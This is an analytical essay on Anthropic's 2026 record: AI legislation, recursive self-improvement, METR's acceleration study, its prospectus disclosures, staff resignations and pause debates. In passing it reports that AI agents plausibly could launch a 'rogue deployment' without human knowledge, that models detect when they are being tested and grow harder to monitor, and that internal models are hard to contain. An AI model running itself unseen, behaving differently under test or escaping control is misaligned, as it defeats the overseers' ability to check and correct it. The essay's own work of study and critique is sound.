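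Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Encode and the Secure AI Project, which both campaign for AI safety laws, also supported it, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI wanted Massachusetts to copy Illinois instead. Its head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI also argued that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the dangers legislators feared. That is a real drawback, and a sensible bill might let urgent defensive releases go ahead before a review.

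Beyond its press statement of support, Anthropic sponsored a poll of 1,264 registered voters, scheduled for release four days before the Massachusetts Senate passed its bill (MassINC Polling Group, *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models*, 2026). State Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions, later spoke at an event where Anthropic's logo appeared on the backdrop (Moberg, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*, Axios, 2026). Anthropic employees gave more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and political committees while legislators were considering new AI rules (Beale, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*, 2026). Unlike the poll, the donations came from employees and do not necessarily reflect company strategy.

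The campaign may still fail. The House version has no AI provisions, and negotiators from the two chambers have until 5 January 2027 to agree (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). They were still deadlocked in early December.

### What the bills would have cost Anthropic

| Bill | What Anthropic already did | Main new burden |
|---|---|---|
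| RAISE, 2025 bill | Published the RSP, which then promised adequate safeguards | Lawsuits for $10–30 million over a missing protocol or inadequate safeguards; 72-hour reports |
| RAISE, final law | Published the RSP | 72-hour reports; fines |
| SB 53 | Published the RSP; let staff report concerns anonymously | Legal duties in place of voluntary ones |
| SB 315 | Commissioned a yearly outside check on its procedures | Stricter rules for auditors; published audits; fines |
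| Tennessee bill | Published plans for catastrophic risks | A child-safety plan, if Claude counted as a chatbot that minors were likely to use |
| Massachusetts proposal | Published Risk Reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases | Outside evaluations at least every 120 days, with access to its best models |

None of these bills would have cost Anthropic much relative to its finances. Even the largest RAISE penalty is tiny compared with the proceeds of its share sale. Most of the bills would also have required its rivals to adopt something Anthropic already did. Its "race to the top" is meant to achieve this, but a company hoping to burden its competitors would want the same thing. The Massachusetts bill would require more of Anthropic itself, because evaluators would examine it on a fixed schedule and could publicly contradict it.

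The safety advocates' charge therefore holds in a narrower form. Anthropic has supported laws under which outsiders check its work and publish their findings, but it criticized the 2025 RAISE bill, which would have let a state penalize it for inadequate safeguards. A legal duty to have adequate safeguards would have become more valuable in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the RSP, because the company could not have changed that duty by rewriting its own policy.

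Amodei asks critics not to attribute every such disagreement to corporate interest. He argues that Anthropic's experience training and releasing models helps it see how a law would work in practice, and that an agency with unlimited power to block releases may be laxer than one that must justify its decisions in court. The argument about agencies is plausible, though he names none that behaved this way. It also does little to explain the objections to RAISE, since New York's attorney general would have had to go to court.

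His other explanation is timing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so Anthropic decided to support transparency first. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding federal rules that go further than RAISE. But in July 2023 he had asked the US Senate for compulsory tests and audits, including checks during training and standards that models must meet before release. Anthropic may have learned from applying the RSP that the tests were less mature than he had thought. If so, it changed its mind about binding rules twice in three years, and the bills it resisted came up between those two changes.

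## Building AI that improves AI

The evaluators in the Massachusetts proposal would have to examine how far a company's models can automate AI research. Many safety advocates fear this ability more than any other, because people might lose control of AI that builds its own successors. Anthropic agrees that such recursive self-improvement (RSI) is dangerous. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that it could "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" and that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". Amodei's critics reply that Anthropic is leading the way to RSI and promoting it to investors while warning the public about it.

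### How the loop works

The most detailed public account of the loop is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in June 2026. It describes a process that is already partly running:

1. **Models write code.** By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent in early 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.
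2. **Models run experiments.** Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 managed a threefold speedup in May 2025. Claude Mythos Preview managed about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.
3. **Models propose ideas.** Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.
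4. **Research speeds up.** Staff can test more ideas in the same time, so the next model is better or arrives sooner.
5. **The next model does more of the work**, and the process repeats.

Revenue adds a second feedback loop. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more computing power. He estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold for OpenAI.

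Anthropic says AI does not yet improve AI on its own, because people still choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an idea. In the supervision experiment, humans chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic sees signs that Claude's judgement is improving. It chose 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. In 127 other moments, where the human's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The test is decent evidence that newer models have better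 judgement than older ones. But because Anthropic chose the 129 moments for the human's mistakes, it is poor evidence that the models have better judgement than Anthropic's researchers.

### What slows it down

If AI speeds up only part of a job, the rest of the job soon takes up most of the time. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose AI makes 80% of a researcher's work ten times faster but doesn't speed up the other 20%. The whole job then takes 28% as long as before, so the researcher is about 3.6 times faster. Even if the automated part took no time, the researcher would be only five times faster. Anthropic has already run into this because its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

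METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, made a similar adjustment to Anthropic's figure for code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, a standard economic formula gives a productivity gain of about 2.8 times, the square root of eight. That assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

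Computing power is the other big constraint. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that engineers can now write and debug an experiment in hours, but still need electricity, clean data and time on a cluster of chips to find out whether the idea works. Writing experiments faster would only lengthen the queue to run them.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the same constraint to reach a much more alarming conclusion. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, which found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. She asks how much AI must be speeding up the researchers to produce a doubling overall:

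- Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra allows for anything from two to three times.
- Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the speed of discovery rises only with the square root of labour. Going two to three times faster therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.
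- The easy discoveries go first, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. She ends up with a rough figure of ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. The agreement with Cotra's calculation is suggestive, but people are bad at estimating this sort of thing, and she could have reached quite different answers with other reasonable assumptions. Her calculation does show that a doubling would be remarkable because computing power limits the loop so much. She says a naive extrapolation from it implies superintelligence within a year. O'Shei objects that such extrapolations neglect the wait for chips.

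Anthropic is trying to shorten the queue for computing power. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), the company has committed to spend more than $530 billion on computing services and leases over the next eight to ten years. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't use it to settle the argument between Cotra and O'Shei.

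### METR's study of Anthropic

A sceptic could reasonably have been unimpressed by the figures Anthropic published in June, which the company had chosen itself. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who complained that the big companies were jumping on a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. Another critic, Noah Giansiracusa, thought that more AI-written code showed only that the technology was helpful.

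METR's later study is harder to dismiss. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on training compute, staff numbers, the use of AI and test scores, including those of models Anthropic had not released.

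The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Overall, METR judged the rate to be "around twice" as fast for tasks with well-specified goals, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

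The Future of Life Institute summarises this as "nearly 2x", which reflects the central estimate but omits the wide range. It also attributes the speedup to Anthropic's pursuit of RSI. METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers reported "signs of life".

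The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes the best objection to the 80% in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024). OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that speedup, because they weren't yet good enough. Anthropic may simply have got the same one-off boost a year later. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots METR's public data and instead suggests a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, plus a milder acceleration of about 1.6 times.

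The next year or so should help decide between these explanations. If Anthropic got a single boost from a new training method, its models should keep improving at roughly the new rate. If AI assistance is driving the acceleration, the rate should keep rising unless a shortage of computing power or something else limits it.

METR may already have seen evidence that answers nostalgebraist, but it can't publish it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This is a good reason, and the same one it gave in 2023 for not publishing its capabilities research. But the redactions mean the public has to take METR's word for the most important part of the argument.

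METR's conflicts of interest with Anthropic are manageable, and METR was open about them. It took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticizes redactions.

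More troubling, Anthropic cancelled part of the study halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion about how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Amodei defends continuing by arguing that safety work can keep up if companies pace themselves. METR's findings would have helped show whether Anthropic was giving safety work enough resources to keep up.

### What Anthropic told its investors

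Anthropic filed its share prospectus on 26 October 2026, three days before METR's team finished. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company disclosed in it that Claude writes over 90% of its own code. The increase from the 80% given in June may reflect a difference in what was counted. Anthropic explained in June that the 80% covered only code merged for production, while its leaders' estimate of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code.

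Critics have paid more attention to what the prospectus and its amendments say about a threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects the rate of AI progress to double, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have at the earlier pace. This is much harder than doubling the productivity of its researchers. AI must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate progress even more if it continues.

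Anthropic changed its account of this threshold twice in fifteen days, as Zinner traces:

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might fail to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past; it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but had not designated any current model as exceeding it |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by its overall progress and what it expected from future models |

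On 9 November Anthropic had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. But Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. Zinner also found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so people who follow Anthropic for safety reasons had to learn about one of its most important safety findings from a document for people buying shares.

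The filings also contained real warnings. Huxiu counts nine safety risks in the original prospectus, six of them about AI itself, including RSI. Zinner quotes Anthropic's warning that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" until no group of people can easily understand or control them. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* that the 2 November amendment went further. Anthropic told investors that it had no plan for safely letting Claude design and build future frontier models entirely by itself, without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if this became technically possible. It was considering changes to its policy to preserve human control.

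### The charge of two faces

Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, criticised Anthropic the day before its shares began trading. Tegmark called it "the most guilty of all the AI companies". He wrote that its executives "wear two faces", warning in public that recursive self-improvement could lead to human extinction while privately going as fast as they can and boasting to prospective investors about a "competitive advantage". Aguirre said the pursuit of recursive self-improvement showed that Anthropic's safety commitments were "not worth the blogs they are posted on". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety, which organised a coalition statement against Anthropic the same day, made the same complaint about the company's pitch to investors.

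Tegmark is wrong if he means that Anthropic hid its pursuit of RSI from the public in 2026. The prospectus is public, and four months before filing it, Anthropic published a long article about how much of its AI development it was handing over to AI. Investors also received warnings about RSI along with the sales pitch. The leaked 2023 pitch deck fits Tegmark's description better, because Anthropic did not write it for the public.

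The charge is stronger as a complaint about emphasis. Mowshowitz read the prospectus closely and found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering. He concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, as personally putting the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Investors would presumably want to know that the person in charge of preventing this considers the risk that high.

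In June, an article in the Miami Herald had proposed judging Anthropic's sincerity by whether its language about slowing down survived review by lawyers and bankers and appeared in the prospectus's list of risks. Anthropic only partly passed this test. The warnings about losing control appeared in the filings, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators on its own and will carry out the rest of Amodei's pacing plan only if the whole industry does. The timing of the June warning also made people suspicious, because it came just as the company was preparing to go public, as Fortune (2026) noted. Still, an RSI warning seems unlikely to reassure shareholders, who might conclude that governments or Anthropic itself will have to slow the business down.

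Anthropic's August risk report is a better example of the company giving different audiences different impressions, though investors were not one of those audiences. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one set of figures in the private report and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

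The public wording was not false. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, and most of the relevant researchers at METR also leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. But a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" would not guess that Anthropic thought the threshold, which it had set itself as an early warning, might already have been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the July models had crossed it, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

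METR (2026) had been harsher about Anthropic's February report, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and questionable framing, and it overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR went on to find roughly that in October.

### How Anthropic compares with OpenAI and Google

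Anthropic's main answer is that recursive self-improvement (RSI) is, in Amodei's words, "starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic". He also presents the company as unusually open, since it has committed to admitting embedded evaluators and wants governments to require its competitors to do the same.

The first point is largely right. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) notes that OpenAI published its own concerns and findings about RSI in December 2025, six months before Anthropic's article, and called RSI potentially dangerous if researchers did not share information. This makes Aguirre's claim that Anthropic is "kickstarting" the pursuit of RSI doubtful, at least without evidence from inside the other companies.

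The claim to openness needs more qualification, because Anthropic's rivals have also given outsiders access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without human knowledge. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI also let METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, spend three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its internal agents.

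But Anthropic does seem to have disclosed more about research speed than OpenAI or Google, for which there are no comparable public figures. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR's description of its access as "unprecedented" and credits Anthropic for allowing the investigation, although he wishes the company had redacted less and wants Congress to demand the full report.

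That makes Tegmark's ranking impossible to establish. Critics can cite an outside estimate of how much AI has accelerated Anthropic because Anthropic let METR produce one, and it would be perverse to treat a rival's silence as a sign of restraint. The best public evidence for the ranking is probably nostalgebraist's observation that Anthropic's models have lately been improving faster than OpenAI's. But as nostalgebraist points out, fast improvement does not show how much of the work AI is doing. It would be much more informative to study OpenAI and Google as METR studied Anthropic, using the same index and dates.

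Even if every company is pursuing recursive self-improvement (RSI), it doesn't follow that Anthropic should try to get there first. Anthropic states in its prospectus that it expects to lose to its rivals without RSI, which gives OpenAI and Google one more reason to hurry.

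## Resignations and dissent among staff

Anthropic has redacted much of the best evidence about how fast its research is moving, and outsiders cannot watch its managers weigh safety against speed. Employees see more of both, but for years they seldom complained in public, and most of the angry resignations over safety were at OpenAI, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. In 2026, however, two Anthropic researchers quit with public warnings, and several colleagues who stayed said openly that they think AI could kill everyone.

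### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma joined Anthropic in 2023 and led its Safeguards Research Team from its formation in early 2025. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* reports that he had studied why chatbots flatter their users, developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, and written one of the first AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. He resigned in February 2026 and posted his farewell letter to colleagues on X, warning that "the world is in peril" from many connected crises, of which AI and biological weapons were only two. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* complained that the letter praised Anthropic at some length before reaching this warning.

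Sharma criticized Anthropic only in general terms and gave no example of a decision that went wrong. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* quotes the main passage, in which he says he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", both in himself and in the organisation, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

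Later that month Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and Purnell quoted Sharma's letter in a report on the change, *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*. It is unclear whether Sharma quit over the change. He may well have known it was coming, given his job, but he left before Anthropic announced it and did not immediately answer Purnell's request for comment. Unless he says more, his letter is evidence of little beyond pressure inside the company.

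### The petition on pacing

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition warning that automated AI research might outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It asked only that the US government support international work on the technical and political means "to deliberately pace the frontier". The signers wanted to make a later slowdown possible and did not call for one now.

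Almost half of the signatories worked at Anthropic. A copy of the list saved that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures, 533 of them from Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a slightly later count of 546 Anthropic signers, or 9.8% of the staff the company had on LinkedIn, compared with 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. The total number of signatures later reached 1,324, according to Willison.

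But the petition was a weak protest against Anthropic. Dario Amodei and several other founders signed it, the company endorsed it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signers also wrote that competition pressures every company not to slow down alone, which is Anthropic's own defence.

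Some signers' comments are more revealing than the petition. Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic, the stage at which a model acquires most of its general abilities. He wrote that handing work to the models had "significantly increased our rate of progress" and that he didn't know where this would top out. He wrote this three months before METR's staff finished their study of the company. Francesca Surraco, also at Anthropic, wanted binding regulation "now, before it's too late".

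The signers disagreed about how serious the danger was. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, although he had seen it pressure companies "to cut corners on safety". His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell said that building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them was "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do".

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the petition was "softpedaling". He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of an equivalent disaster, the authorities would close it immediately, and its engineers would look foolish promising "dramatically better commutes". Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was too soft but defended the vagueness because it let people sign without endorsing any particular view of the danger. He is probably right that a petition written by Soares would have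 lost most of the famous names, though the public would have learned much more about what the remaining signers believed.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, was one of the Anthropic employees who signed. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic over the previous three years, and wrote that neither was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought that Anthropic's staff, unlike OpenAI's, had grasped what was at stake, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

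Coxon was more careful in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what would come next because "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing ahead. Zarkesh, the former team leader who wrote to his old colleagues, made the same complaint about Anthropic's distrust of its rivals. Coxon finally left over the combination of pressure to race and models that were getting harder to monitor, partly because they can now detect when someone is testing them.

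His testimony is therefore good evidence that Anthropic is racing and that its staff know it, but no evidence that it has broken a safety rule. He had worked there for only four months, which critics emphasized and which does limit what he could have seen. But leaving so early cost him money, because his first Anthropic shares would have vested two months later. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which might have been awkward if he had attacked only Anthropic.

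Coxon suggested some remedies but did not develop them into a plan. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes him as writing that the solution might require costly steps such as "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", and that the final stage of AI development "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Given these suggestions, Fortune's (2026) complaint that he didn't say what he wanted people to do is a little unfair. His main appeal was to other researchers, whom he urged to stop putting their heads down on the grounds that "it's happening anyway" and to "call for different conditions".

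Anthropic first responded with a bland statement to CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Five days after the resignation, Amodei, who had just published his plan for pacing, told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". paddo argues that Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing, since he accepted Coxon's account of the danger and kept building. The posts also reached politicians. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

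### The colleagues who agreed with him

Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, which came with a similar warning, had reached about 6 million. paddo attributes the difference to the replies to Coxon, in which people who still worked at the companies confirmed what he said.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one.

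Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Anna Wang, a member of Anthropic's technical staff who previously worked at Google DeepMind, called Coxon's view "a common sentiment amongst my peers", according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026).

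Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate rather than a measurement. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The typical answer rose to 10% when the question specified humans losing control of AI. It should not have risen, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, which suggests that answers to these questions depend heavily on the wording. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan is more useful, because he is in a position to know and gains nothing obvious by saying it.

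The replies are also evidence against the idea that Anthropic's leaders fake their fear in public. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than they do in private, and Marks's remark about seniority supports this claim. Safety advocates can still object that these people sound too calm in public.

### Fears about unreleased models

Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported on 24 November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be safely released. According to Faisal's summary in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (2026), the sources said these models were far more capable than anything on sale and were difficult, sometimes impossible, to contain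 or control even in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products to a limited group of customers, or stop training stronger models.

These claims are more specific than anything Sharma or Coxon wrote, but they are harder to check because the sources are anonymous and readers cannot tell which claims apply to Anthropic and which to OpenAI. An unreleased model is also not necessarily a sign of alarm. In August, Anthropic disclosed that it had a stronger model, "Model 2", which it did not plan to sell. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to release.

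Keeping the strongest models inside the company would protect the public from customers who might misuse them, but it would do much less about the danger safety advocates fear most. An internal model can still help build its successor, with fewer outsiders watching, and Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic seems to accept this. It told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Six days later, news came that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The timing suggests that the worried employees had some influence, or at least that their managers shared the worry.

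### Should a worried researcher stay?

In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found Hubinger's reply more shocking than the resignation. Many people will share that reaction, because if an engineer thought a product had a 10% chance of killing everyone, it would seem obvious that he should stop working on it.

But Hubinger's 10% figure covers AI from every developer. If he quit, Anthropic would still train its next model, and someone else would lead its alignment research, quite possibly someone less skilled or less worried. His decision should depend on whether the danger is greater with him at Anthropic or without him, and the figure doesn't help answer that.

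*Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) applied the same reasoning to Coxon, suggesting that it would be better for everyone if he raised his concerns from within, unless Anthropic was ignoring him completely. This argument is much less convincing for Coxon than for Hubinger. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so he would have needed enough influence over the company to outweigh the effect of his own work, and a researcher who has been there for four months rarely has that. Hubinger's work is aimed at the danger itself, although safer models are also easier to sell, and a respected alignment team helps Anthropic recruit people like Coxon.

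Amodei's theory of the race to the top also gives staff a reason to leave, though he doesn't present it that way. He says rivals improve when recruits tell them which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. By the same logic, Anthropic should improve when departing staff tell it which irresponsible practice made them leave. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may name a practice only to seem like a good cultural fit, but someone who gives up shares by leaving is at least harder to suspect of that. Resignations put the most pressure on a company when staff can leave for a more careful one. Leike left OpenAI and now works at Anthropic, a competitor, whereas Coxon left the industry altogether, so no rival gained.

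One resignation will not stop a company with thousands of employees, but every worried researcher can give that reason for staying, just as every worried investor could say that one investment makes no difference. If the 546 Anthropic signers jointly threatened to quit unless the company met a specific condition, it would be very hard for Amodei to ignore them.

Money complicates resignation and dissent. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of surviving. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would really do so once the share sale had made them rich. Nobody is offering Thomas that exact trade, but the nearest equivalent is to sell his shares and pay for independent safety work, which he could do without resigning.

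Coxon's remark about Slack raises the separate problem of consent, which a good argument for staying does not solve. Even if Hubinger does reduce the danger and Anthropic is the most careful company in the race, its employees would still be risking the lives of billions of people who never agreed to it. Anthropic can answer that other companies would create the risk without it, but that does not mean anyone has consented to Anthropic taking part.

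### The employees who say nothing

People who resign in alarm get attention, while most of those who stay never explain why. A reader who knows Anthropic only through Sharma and Coxon will probably overestimate how many of its staff think it is behaving badly. Journalists' anonymous sources are also a skewed sample, since contented employees have less reason to contact a reporter.

Other biases work in the opposite direction. People who thought Anthropic's whole strategy was wrong mostly never applied for a job there, and those who stay have salaries, shares and friendships to lose by criticizing it. Far more Anthropic employees signed the petition than resigned in protest, yet about nine in ten did not sign. Some of them presumably disagreed with it, while others may have been too busy or too far from the research to have an opinion.

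An anonymous survey of the whole staff would be much better evidence, particularly if an outside body ran it and published the response rate. It should ask about events as well as fears, for example whether employees have ever seen a manager shorten a safety test to meet a launch date. The absence of public dissent is a poor substitute for such a survey. Of the first 1,134 people to sign *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 withheld their names, even though the petition asked only for preparations and Anthropic's chief executive had signed it.

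## Anthropic's refusal to call for a pause

Dario Amodei signed the July petition, which asked for the means to slow AI down later, but he has never called on companies to stop now. Halt advocates find this hard to square with his warnings that people could lose control of AI. But his position has changed a good deal since 2023, and by December 2026 he was saying a global pause was worth trying for.

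### From the 2023 letter to pacing

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI companies to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. In October 2025 it organised a second statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public strongly supported it. Amodei signed neither, although the second would have allowed work on weaker models to continue.

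Not all of Anthropic's safety critics wanted a pause in 2023 either. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz calls the first pause letter a mistake and says he thought so at the time.

Amodei described AI's dangers at length in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He wanted governments to begin with limited rules, and wrote that anything much stronger would "depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was too simple to suppress, and that if all companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going.

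Harlan Stewart of MIRI accused Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic had written that it should act as though AI might be extremely hard to make safe unless it had good evidence to the contrary. Now Amodei wanted evidence of danger first. The two positions don't quite conflict, because the first concerns Anthropic's own behavior and the second concerns when governments should force others to act. Still, a company that assumed the worst in its own planning would hardly have ruled out slowing down.

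Anthropic softened its position in June, in an article by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about AI that builds AI. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (Reece, 2026) quotes their view that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". They suggested a global agreement loosely modelled on the treaties that limited intermediate-range nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American, they said all the leading companies would have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed down.

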